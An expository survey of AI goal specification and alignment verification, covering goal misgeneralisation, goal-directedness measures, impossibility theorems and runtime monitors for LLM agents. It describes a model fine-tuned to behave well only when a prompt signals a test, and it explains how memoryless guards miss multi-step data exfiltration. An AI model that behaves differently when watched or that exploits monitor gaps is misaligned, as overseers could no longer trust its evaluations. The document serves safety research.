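Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced this failure in a trained network. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward was exactly what the researchers intended. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently.

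They call this goal misgeneralisation. In a new situation, the agent keeps its skills but appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was trained on. They consider it potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to cause very bad outcomes.

The agent might have been heading for the wall rather than just going right, so the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent went through it all 114 times it got there. In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although its training hadn't settled whether the goal was yellow things or lines.

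Measuring how often an agent collects the coin would have been a poor way to discover the problem, because an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it anyway. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level later collected them anywhere. But in a maze game, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept relying on location until the region containing its target was quite large, so there is no general rule for how much variety is enough.

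### The logical form of a goal

Let U be a utility function, which gives each outcome a score, and let E be a set of environments. To say that an agent has a goal is to claim roughly that

there is a U such that, for all e in E: the assumption that the agent pursues U predicts its behaviour in e well.

An input-output specification over a box has the form

for all x in the box: Q(f(x)).

If someone specifies U, for example as "reach the coin", the words "there is" are no longer needed and the two forms look more alike. They differ again when a developer wants to prove that an agent *lacks* a bad goal. The developer then has to show that for every U in some forbidden class, there is an environment in which U predicts the agent's behaviour badly. The specification languages described earlier can't express a claim that alternates "for all" with "there exists".

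A single counterexample refutes an input-output specification, but one wrong turn in a hundred doesn't refute the claim that a mouse is after the cheese, because that claim only has to predict well across many decisions taken together. The claim also depends on how the environment responds, not just on the agent's outputs, since whether a move is good depends on what happens afterwards. This is hard to see in the corridor example, which involves only single moves, but it would be clear on a longer route around obstacles.

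Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested a claim of this form on 108 agents. They trained each agent in small mazes to reach one object, such as a red cross, and then retrained most of them to reach another. They then put every agent in mazes containing two objects at once, a setup none had seen in training. The 24 objects made 276 possible pairs.

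For each agent, they gave every object a score and predicted that the agent would choose A over B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(score(B) − score(A))).

If A scores 1 more than B, the agent should choose A 73% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the data, and the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. So 24 numbers summarise most of an agent's choices across 276 environments, even though nothing in training required the choices to be consistent. The evidence covers only one kind of maze.

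Their results also show why knowing what an agent was last trained to do isn't enough. After retraining on the second object, the agents still placed some value on features of the first. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent preferred the right colour to the right shape.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view, people are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps them predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on this view by proposing a numerical measure of how well attributing a goal to a system predicts its behavior. The measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), where entropy is a measure of randomness.

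In their example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The candidate utility function U gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The calculation goes as follows:

1. For each average utility the mouse could achieve, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except how well it does. For a single decision, each move then has a probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). If β is 0, the moves are random, and as β grows, the better move becomes certain.
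2. Choose the β that best predicts the real mouse. The predicted probability of moving towards the cheese is exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)), which equals 0.8 when β = ln 2, or about 0.69.
3. Calculate the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to the mouse's moves: 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.
4. Subtract the same quantity for a random guess, ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is 0.19.

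For an agent that makes several decisions, the formula is

MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [ln π_β(d) − ln(1/n)],

where the sum runs over the agent's decisions, π_β(d) is the predicted probability of the move d that it makes, and n is the number of moves available. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β may be negative and U then predicts its behaviour perfectly.

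When the goal is unknown, the method searches a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a grid world where the agent had to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff. As they enlarged the region, the score for the official goal fell, because success became easier and so gave less evidence of deliberate pursuit. The best score found by the search stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest part of the region, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the official one. Their search used a neural network and might miss the best utility function, so its result is only a lower bound on the highest score.

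The corridor shows how much MEG depends on the environments. We consider only the agent's first move, and give each goal a value of 1 if the move serves it and −1 if it doesn't. In the four tested layouts, the agent that always moves right has an MEG of 0.69 for both "go right" and "reach the coin". Over all 20 layouts, its MEG is still 0.69 for "go right" but drops to 0 for "reach the coin", because it moves towards the coin only half the time. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG measures prediction only in the situations an agent encounters. They suggest that true goals might be the ones that keep predicting behaviour when circumstances change, but leave this for future work.

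Input-output specifications face a more serious problem when the utility function U can score the agent's own actions. Any agent that always responds to the same input in the same way then gets the maximum goal-directedness score, because some U rewards exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes would reveal little. They avoid the problem by scoring outcomes in the environment instead, but an input-output specification of a language model covers only the text.

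### Directedness relative to capability

An agent can fail at a task because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's performance with the best it could do using the abilities it has:

GD = (actual − random) / (full use of capabilities − random).

All three quantities are average scores on a task. Suppose random actions would score 2, the model scores 5, and it would score 8 if it made full use of its capabilities. Its goal-directedness is (5 − 2) / (8 − 2) = 0.5. A weaker model that also scores 5 but could do no better has a goal-directedness of 1.

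The hard part is estimating the 8. The researchers used tasks that split into parts and tested each part separately. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. For a 9 cm block, one measurement is typically off by 0.9 cm, and the average of nine is typically off by 0.3 cm. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall a tower it would build if it made errors of the same size in the full task and chose the two blocks it estimated to be tallest.

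The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most did not fully use their capabilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across the four main tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects something more general than skill at one task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but it still fell short of its capabilities.

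These scores describe models that have since been replaced. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the scores also assume a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one. If it also held back on the small task, the estimate of its capabilities would be too low and its goal-directedness score would be too high.

The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, and a model that consistently pursued that goal would take few measurements and get a low score. "GD is at least 0.9" can be a precise requirement on average scores over many runs, but it can't reveal a goal that nobody thought to score.

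### Is there a fact about what the goal is?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure is objective, and that a score describes how well a chosen model fits a system rather than a property of the system.

In one example, the grid contains no cheese, so a mouse looking for cheese can't do better than one wandering at random. MEG is then 0 for every mouse. The capability-relative measure is undefined because the random, actual and best scores are equal, which makes the formula 0/0. This seems a reasonable result for a behavioural test, since no behaviour in that grid would be evidence of whether the mouse wants cheese. The mouse may still like cheese, but testing that would require a different grid.

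Their point about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or anything that stops its hunger. Experimenters can swap the cheese for cream cheese or put it where the mouse can't eat it until later, but each test still leaves more than one possible goal.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to walk through text versions of small grids to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to its performance, as one would expect if it was pursuing the square itself. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key first. But when the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.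 One could describe its goal as "reach the square", with some mistakes, or as "reach the square, and collect keys if they are close". Tests on more grids could show which description better predicts its moves, but someone has to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a longer description.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that these measures treat everything around the agent as a fixed environment. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may move away from it as a bluff. An observer who sees only the move can't tell whether the mouse is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Modelling each mouse's expectations about the other quickly becomes computationally intractable. That is a serious practical limit, but a goal that takes too much computation to identify may still exist.

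Looking inside the system may not settle the matter either. In an experiment with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks, a classifier given the networks' raw weights could not predict which task each had learned. The researchers concede that the classifier may be to blame.

Supporters of measurement accept part of this argument. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) also builds on Dennett's view, which it summarises as saying that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. The paper proposes a different measure, which compares how likely a behaviour is to result from optimising a randomly chosen reward with how likely it is to be chosen at random. A stricter version uses rewards given in only a few states, which favours agents that plan further ahead.

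The objection succeeds against the claim that behaviour identifies a single goal. It is weaker against the narrower claim that, once people have fixed the environments, the candidate goals and the measure, the score doesn't depend on who calculates it. Over the 20 corridor layouts, "go right" predicts the second agent's moves and "reach the coin" does not. For safety, the weakness is that the list of candidates may omit the goal people ought to worry about. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather watch agents in realistic simulations without attributing goals to them, but simulations also cover only the situations that somebody thought to include.

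### Could a finite table contain a goal?

A finite specification can express a goal for a real language model, even though a goal concerns situations not yet met and there seems to be no end to these. The model's prompts have a limited length, so, as the first section noted, it has finitely many possible inputs, and every situation it can face reaches it as one of them. A table listing the probability of every next token for each prompt would show what the model would do in all of these situations, including those not yet met. If a model acts well only while it is being watched, the table would also include its bad behaviour, provided that some prompt would trigger it.

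Any functional property is then a list of acceptable tables. In the corridor, an agent's table has 20 rows with two possible moves in each, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible tables. Exactly one of them has the agent move towards the coin in every layout, and a specification can identify it by listing 20 moves. The next section discusses whether an algorithm can decide such properties for systems without these limits.

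Nobody could list every row of the table, even for short prompts, but a short rule can sometimes replace the table. The rule "Move towards the coin" covers the 20 layouts of the corridor and would also cover the 9,900 layouts of a corridor with 100 squares.

But the rule is short because it refers to the goal. This works in the corridor, where the coin's position is a number in the input and "towards" is an inequality. In a photograph or a conversation, no input number represents the coin, let alone "more influence over the company". Someone would have to supply an oracle that recognises these things, as they would for harm. Without one, the specification has to list the right moves case by case, and writing that list requires knowing in advance what an agent with that goal would do in each case.

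Requiring only that a model have no goal of its own would spare a developer from naming one, but even harmless agents would fail the requirement. Every table with one fixed move per row is optimal for some utility function U that rewards exactly those moves. With finitely many tables, "there is a U" could in principle be written as a very long series of "or"s, but the requirement is meaningful only if U has to be simple or has to score outcomes in the world. Brown and Young's 24 scores are informative because they predict 276 environments, whereas a list of 276 separate preferences would fit the data even better and explain nothing. People again have to decide how simple U must be.

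Even a complete table records only how a model responds with its present weights, which developers change whenever they retrain it. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove that two models with identical outputs for every input can behave differently after the same update. The two bridge models in the previous section also gave identical answers while, on one account, holding different beliefs, but in this case the hidden difference can later show up in behaviour. If having a goal includes how an agent would adapt to further training, a specification of its current inputs and outputs leaves that part out.

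## Do impossibility theorems settle whether alignment can be verified?

Several papers from 2026 argue that no method can verify that an AI system is aligned, meaning that it behaves as people intend. They draw heavily on two older results, Rice's theorem and the NP-completeness of ReLU verification. Both results concern whether, or how quickly, an algorithm can decide a property that has already been defined, so neither can show whether a specification can express harmlessness or honesty.

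### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given functional property, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. Functional properties, which computer scientists also call semantic, concern what a program computes. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, and an algorithm can check some of these. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which an algorithm can check by counting them.

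*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) explains the idea with an adversarial program. Suppose someone claims to have a verifier that can decide, for any program, whether it is aligned. An opponent writes a program that contains a copy of the verifier and can reproduce its own code. The program runs the verifier on itself, then misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves well if it is "misaligned". The verifier therefore either gives the wrong verdict on this program or never reaches one, which is also a failure.

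This argument works only if the program has enough memory and time to run the verifier. Rice's theorem assumes programs with unlimited memory and time, but a real language model amounts to a finite table of inputs and outputs, which a verifier could in principle check row by row. That would take far more computation than the model can do in a single reply, so the model couldn't run this verifier on itself.

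Gumbau Mezquita assumes that safety concerns only what a system does. On the representational account, honesty isn't a functional property, so Rice's theorem doesn't cover it, but an input-output specification can't express it either.

### Why ReLU verification is NP-complete

Networks made of ReLUs and linear steps always finish their calculation, and an algorithm can decide whether they meet any given linear specification, but it may take a long time. Katz and colleagues claimed in *Reluplex* that finding a counterexample is NP-complete, and Sälzer and Lange repaired flaws in the proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021).

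A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the evidence is a list of which ReLUs are active. Once the list is fixed, the network is linear, and a standard algorithm quickly finds a counterexample that fits the list if there is one. But n ReLUs have 2ⁿ possible lists.

To show that the problem is also as hard as any other in NP, the proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Suppose someone has to answer yes or no to each of A, B, C and D so that three conditions hold:

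- A or B is yes.
- A is no, B is yes or C is no.
- B is no, C is yes or D is yes.

A network can take the four answers as 0s and 1s and output the number of conditions they meet. The specification "the output is always below 3" is true exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Here it is false, because answering yes to B and C meets all three conditions. A verifier that was fast for every network would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly. Most computer scientists believe no algorithm can do this, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

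The flaw in the original proof concerned inputs between 0 and 1, which aren't answers to the puzzle. Sälzer and Lange exclude them by adding, for each input x, the output

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. The specification then restricts the count only where all these extra outputs are 0.

Sälzer and Lange also prove that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one layer and one output, so using a simple network doesn't avoid the hardness. But NP-hardness concerns the worst cases among all networks and specifications, so it is compatible with Reluplex's success on most of the collision-avoidance networks.

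### Agarwal's trilemma

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Ayushi Agarwal (2026) applies both results to alignment. Agarwal defines an AI system as a function with adjustable parameters and supposes that an alignment objective gives each system a score between 0 and 1. A system is aligned if its score is at least 1 − δ, where δ is a chosen tolerance. A verification procedure takes a system and returns "aligned" or "unaligned", and it is tractable if it runs in time polynomial in the size of the parameters.

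Agarwal then argues for two barriers:

- **The semantic barrier.** A sound and complete verifier can't be tractable, because of NP-completeness for ReLU networks and Rice's theorem for systems that can run any program.
- **The statistical barrier.** A sound and tractable verifier can't be complete, because it has time to examine only finitely many inputs, and an aligned and a misaligned system may agree on all of them.

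Together these barriers are meant to give a trilemma, in which a verifier can have any two of soundness, completeness and tractability but not all three. Either barrier alone would be enough, since each amounts to the claim that no verifier has all three.

Agarwal claims that the semantic barrier covers any non-trivial alignment property, which is too broad for ReLU networks. For example, "the output is positive when every input is 0" is a non-trivial functional property, since some networks have it and others lack it, but running the network once decides it. ReLU networks have no counterpart to Rice's theorem, so hardness has to be proved separately for each kind of property. Sälzer and Lange proved it for linear specifications. If P ≠ NP, the trilemma therefore holds for a verifier that has to handle every ReLU network and every linear specification.

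### A cutoff that the verifier can read

Agarwal illustrates the statistical barrier with a classifier that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is above a cutoff θ, and 0 otherwise. The classifier counts as aligned if it outputs 1 for at least 95% of inputs, so θ must be at most 0.05. For example, a classifier with a cutoff of 0.04 is aligned, but one with a cutoff of 0.06 isn't.

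| Input x | Output with cutoff 0.04 | Output with cutoff 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 |

A verifier that tries only inputs such as 0.02, 0.10 and 0.90 gets the same answers from both, so it must either certify both, which makes it unsound, or reject both, which makes it incomplete. Agarwal proves that for any n inputs, the boundary between aligned and misaligned cutoffs can be placed so that a sound verifier rejects an interval of aligned systems at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. For example, if the nine inputs are 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 and the boundary is at 0.05, a sound verifier has to reject every classifier with a cutoff between 0 and 0.05.

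But that proof relies on setting the boundary after the verifier has chosen its inputs. If the boundary is given in advance, the verifier can test x = 0.05. The output is 1 exactly when the cutoff is below 0.05, so this one query gives the right verdict on every classifier except one whose cutoff is exactly 0.05. Nobody knows of such an input for a language model, so the general worry about finite testing remains.

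The proof doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the parameters. The classifier has one parameter, θ, so such a verifier can compare θ with 0.05 and be sound, complete and fast. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, but the proof assumes that the verifier learns about the system only by querying it.

Agarwal also claims that the statistical barrier would remain even if P equalled NP. This is wrong for a verifier that reads the weights. If P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could decide every linear specification for every ReLU network, so the trilemma would not hold for those specifications.

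The paper's experiment shows how reading the weights avoids the need for queries. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs to give an output of at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1. Interval arithmetic certified boxes covering up to 49% of this square and was inconclusive for larger ones. Every certified box contains infinitely many inputs, so no finite set of tests could have ruled out a violation there.

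The failure on the whole square is more likely due to the looseness of interval arithmetic than to the statistical barrier, which Agarwal takes it to confirm. Each ReLU switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a square into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so a verifier could determine exactly whether the property holds by solving at most 529 small linear problems. The property may also be false, since the network was right on only 95% of a grid of test points.

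Agarwal concedes that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to deployed language models, because they have fixed context windows and finite precision, and relies on NP-hardness for them instead. The paper's practical advice still holds despite these objections. Anyone making a safety claim should state which of the three properties they are giving up and which inputs the claim covers, and shouldn't treat good benchmark scores alone as a sound certificate.

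### Tests that a model can recognise

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a result that is explicitly about testing. Two hypotheses about a model's alignment are normatively indistinguishable if they predict the same results in every test the evaluator runs. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes behaviour in finitely many situations.
2. The model can respond to cues that are correlated with being tested.
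3. Some pair of hypotheses predicts the same behaviour in all the tested situations but different behaviour elsewhere.

So the tests can't determine which of the two hypotheses is true. The proof is short because the third assumption already contains most of the conclusion, so the important question is whether real models can satisfy that assumption. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when a prompt openly signalled a test and to behave differently when the prompt conveyed the same intent only implicitly. This shows that ordinary training can produce such a model, but it doesn't show that developers produce one by accident.

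In a simpler example, an agent crosses a bridge over lava on a ten-by-ten grid. The bridge has guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, so an agent that takes a dangerous shortcut when they are missing would pass every test. In real use, the guardrails are missing half the time.

Santos-Grueiro also bounds how far a model's behaviour can differ between tests and real use. The probability of any action can differ by at most √(2I), where I is the information, in nats, that the model's observations give about whether it is being tested. If the guardrails are the only difference between the two settings, I is about 0.22 and the bound is about 66 percentage points. If the model can't tell the settings apart, the bound is 0. Making tests resemble real use therefore helps, although finite tests can still miss rare failures.

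The theorem doesn't limit proof in the same way. A language model receives cues through its prompt, so the situations in which it would misbehave are also inputs. If a verifier checked a specification over all layouts, with and without guardrails, the agent that takes the shortcut would fail. Santos-Grueiro argues that verifying alignment requires information beyond inputs and outputs. A verifier already uses such information when it reads the weights, even if the specification is written only in terms of inputs and outputs.

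The theorem also doesn't limit what specifications can express. Unlike the two bridge models in the identical-answers argument, Santos-Grueiro's hypotheses differ in some situations outside the tests, so a specification that covers those situations can distinguish them.

### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita considers both fixed systems and systems that rewrite themselves. For a fixed system with unlimited inputs, he relies on Rice's theorem. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* had proposed avoiding the problem by using only machines that are guaranteed to halt. He replies with Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary logical statement is true in every finite structure. So even if every possible computer is finite, no general method can certify a safety property across all of them. But he accepts that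 exhaustive search can decide a property of one fixed finite structure, and a particular language model on particular hardware is such a structure.

For systems that change, he represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its safety status will stay the same after the next step. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "the next step preserves safety". It assumes that:

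- a program that never answers anything counts as unsafe, and so does its successor;
- the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe;
- two programs that compute the same function always have successors that compute the same function.

The assumption about silence doesn't fit harmlessness, since a program that never answers can't give harmful advice, but a similar proof covers that case. The assumption about successors is a bigger problem, because Bakman and colleagues' proof about models with identical outputs shows that retraining a neural network doesn't generally satisfy it.

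Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. Suppose a program is safe if it answers every question, and the rule is that if its answer to question 0 is even, its successor adds 2 to every answer. Otherwise, the successor never answers anything. This rule meets all the assumptions. If a program answers 0 to every question, its first successor answers 2 to every question, the next answers 4, and so on. The behaviour changes at every step, but it is easy to prove that every version is safe.

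A chatbot with a fixed filter is a more practical example. The proof that every answer the chatbot sends has passed the filter doesn't depend on the language model, so it still holds however often the developer retrains the model.

The papers by Agarwal, Santos-Grueiro and Gumbau Mezquita are preprints that list no journal or conference, so they appear not to have been peer reviewed.

### Results for transformers

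Language models are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different positions in a text. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, cites hardness results for ReLU networks and transformers in arguing that nobody can guarantee alignment in general. It is a position paper, also without a named venue, and it proves no new theorem. Two of the main results for transformers appeared at ICLR, a peer-reviewed machine learning conference.

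Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study transformers that read a text and either accept or reject it. They ask whether an algorithm can decide if a given transformer accepts at least one text. A verifier has to solve this problem to show, for example, that a filter never accepts a text of a forbidden kind. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study a simplified transformer with "unique hard" attention, in which each attention unit draws on exactly one position. They also report a 2026 result on softmax attention, the kind that language models normally use.

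| Transformer | Text length | Precision | Difficulty of deciding whether it accepts any text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard attention, with detailed information about position | unlimited | unlimited, or growing slowly with the text | undecidable |
| Softmax attention, without information about position | unlimited | finite but with no fixed limit | undecidable |
| The type in the first row | at most n tokens | unlimited | decidable, NP-complete as n grows |
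| Encoders with arbitrary information about position | unlimited | fixed number of bits | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Unique hard attention | unlimited | unlimited or fixed | decidable, EXPSPACE-complete |

Real models have limits on length and precision, and these limits make verification decidable. But NEXPTIME-hard and EXPSPACE-complete problems have no algorithm that is fast in every case, even if P equals NP.

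The proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues shows that some of the difficulty comes from small transformers that accept only extremely long texts. They build transformers that accept a text only if it consists of correctly numbered blocks, such as 0000, 0001 and 0010, whose contents follow the rules of a tiling puzzle. With n-digit binary numbers, each row of the puzzle has 2ⁿ tiles, and there may be an enormous number of rows. The shortest accepted text can have at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols. For n = 6, that is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, far longer than any prompt a language model can take. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformer that can't encode such large counters and may be easier to verify.

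All these results limit what can be verified, not what a specification can express. They also apply only to complete methods. Sälzer and colleagues point out that their undecidability result doesn't rule out incomplete ones.

### One model and one property

Großmann acknowledges that the hardness results concern worst cases and don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify. He argues that they still matter because a general guarantee has to hold in rare and difficult cases too. His argument is right about inputs, since a proof that a model is safe has to cover its rare prompts. But the hardness theorems concern the worst cases among *systems*. A verifier can prove that one model is safe on every prompt in a region even if the verifier would fail on some other model.

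Undecidability doesn't apply to a single question. Whether a particular model ever outputs a particular password has a yes-or-no answer, so either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" is correct. We may not know which one, but Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works for all programs. Similarly, NP-hardness concerns how the time grows as problems get larger, and it sets no minimum time for any one problem.

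Developers can also choose systems that are easier to verify. Kaulen's image classifiers were trained to be certifiable, and the filtered chatbot is easy to verify however large its language model is. A regulator who had to give a correct verdict on every submitted model would face the worst cases, including models designed to be hard to analyse. The regulator could avoid this by approving only models that came with a proof, but would then have to reject some safe models whose developers couldn't find one.

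Gumbau Mezquita also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that some true statements about arithmetic have no proof in a given formal system. But if a model has finitely many possible prompts and a program can check the postcondition, any true specification can be proved by listing the model's outputs for every prompt and checking them. Nobody could write out that list, so a practical proof would have to be much shorter, and none of these theorems shows whether one exists for a particular model and property.

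## What can be specified about an agent's actions instead of its network?

The filtered chatbot was easy to verify because the proof covered a few lines of ordinary software, not the language model. Developers can verify an agent the same way by specifying which tool calls its framework, the software around the model, may carry out and in what order.

### Actions, policies and traces

A typed action is one of a fixed list of operations, with arguments of a stated kind. An office assistant might have three: read(file), write(file, text) and send(recipient, file). A trace is the sequence of actions that the agent takes, together with the states it passes through. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, write it as

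s₀ –a₀→ s₁ –a₁→ … –aₙ₋₁→ sₙ,

where each a is an action and each s is a state. A policy determines which traces are acceptable.

Policies are often easy to write because an action's arguments have plain meanings, as the inputs of the collision-avoidance networks did. A recipient is an address and a payment is a number, so one can write "no payment above $500" without defining harm.

Some policies concern the order of actions. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, define a safety property as a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens when. In this notation, "after reading a secret file, send nothing outside" is

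G (read_secret → G ¬send_outside),

where G means "now and at every later point" and ¬ means "not". The table shows two traces of the office assistant. The salaries file is secret and the supplier is outside the company.

| Step | Passing trace | Failing trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | send notes.txt to the supplier | read the salaries file |
| 2 | read the salaries file | write a summary to notes.txt |
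| 3 | write a summary to notes.txt | send notes.txt to the supplier |

In the failing trace, the supplier receives the salaries, but both traces contain the same three calls with the same arguments. A check that evaluates each call separately returns the same result for a call wherever it occurs. To accept the passing trace, it has to allow all three calls, so it also accepts the failing trace.

A monitor with one bit of memory can tell the traces apart. The bit starts at 0 and becomes 1 when the agent reads a secret file, and the monitor blocks every outside send while the bit is 1. The monitor is a finite-state machine with two states and does one small step of work per call.

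*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) tests such a monitor on four kinds of rule. One allows a refund only after a policy check, which in temporal logic is

(¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund,

meaning that there is no refund until a check, or no refund at all. For each kind, the researchers built a violating trace in which every call was acceptable by itself. Their monitor caught all four violations, and a guard without memory caught none. Since they designed the traces so that such a guard must fail, the test illustrates the difference but doesn't measure how often it matters.

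Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) characterised exactly which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program run. A monitor that can only stop an agent can't make it act, so it can't enforce "every complaint eventually gets an answer". It also observes only one run, so it can't enforce a relational specification such as "nothing sent outside depends on the salaries", which would require comparing runs with different salaries in the file. It can enforce the stricter one-bit rule instead, but that rule blocks every outside message once the assistant has read the salaries, including harmless ones such as a lunch order to a café.

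### Rules checked before each action

AgentSpec is a language for writing rules with three parts: an event that triggers the rule, a condition to check, and a response. For example, before any bank transfer, if the recipient isn't a verified family member, the software asks the user to confirm. The language has no temporal operators, but a condition can be a Python function that receives the trace so far, so a programmer could still write the salaries rule by hand.

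The software evaluates these rules while the agent runs, and nobody proves anything about them in advance. Wang and colleagues gave 750 risky instructions in 25 categories to an agent that writes and runs Python. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts, or 79%. The researchers report more than 90%, which fits their counts without two categories where, they say, the agent's code did not contain the flaw in question. They then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 harmless ones run. The rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs that could leak information through side effects such as timing.

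The rules did better for a simulated household robot, whose actions are simple operations such as "pick" and "pour". The robot completed no hazardous tasks in any of ten categories, while its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. Evaluating the rules' conditions also added little delay, about 3 milliseconds for the code agent, whose average run took 25 seconds.

Another system, Agent-C, has a language for temporal rules. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes how it applies them while the model is writing a tool call, so the model can produce only calls that comply. Dantas and colleagues report that in retail and airline tasks, this raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 also completed 70.6% of tasks, up from 66.1%, because it got a permitted alternative instead of a refusal.

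### Policy code with a proof

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, add a proof. A user writes a request in English, such as "The agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses." A language model turns it into a short Python function that allows or denies an action, and also writes a precondition and a postcondition for that function. After some automated tests, a program verifier called Nagini tries to prove

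{C_pre} p {C_post},

which means that if C_pre holds before the function p runs, C_post holds afterwards. This is an input-output specification, but for a few lines of Python instead of a network with billions of parameters. Once the proof succeeds, the function checks each action before the agent carries it out.

The proof covers only the function. At run time, another language model extracts the function's arguments from the agent's prompt and output. In an example from the system's instructions, the text is a request to email "alex@example.com and Dona Jhonson", and the extracted recipients are alex@example.com and dona@example.com. The second address doesn't appear in the text. If Dona's real address belonged to another company, the function could correctly approve the guessed address while the email went outside the company.

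Miculicich and colleagues tested the system against several kinds of attack, including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. They compared it with a plain guardrail, a language model that is given the policy and checks whether the agent complies. Both defenses reduced the attacks' success rate to 0%, so they differed in how many of the user's tasks the agent still completed.

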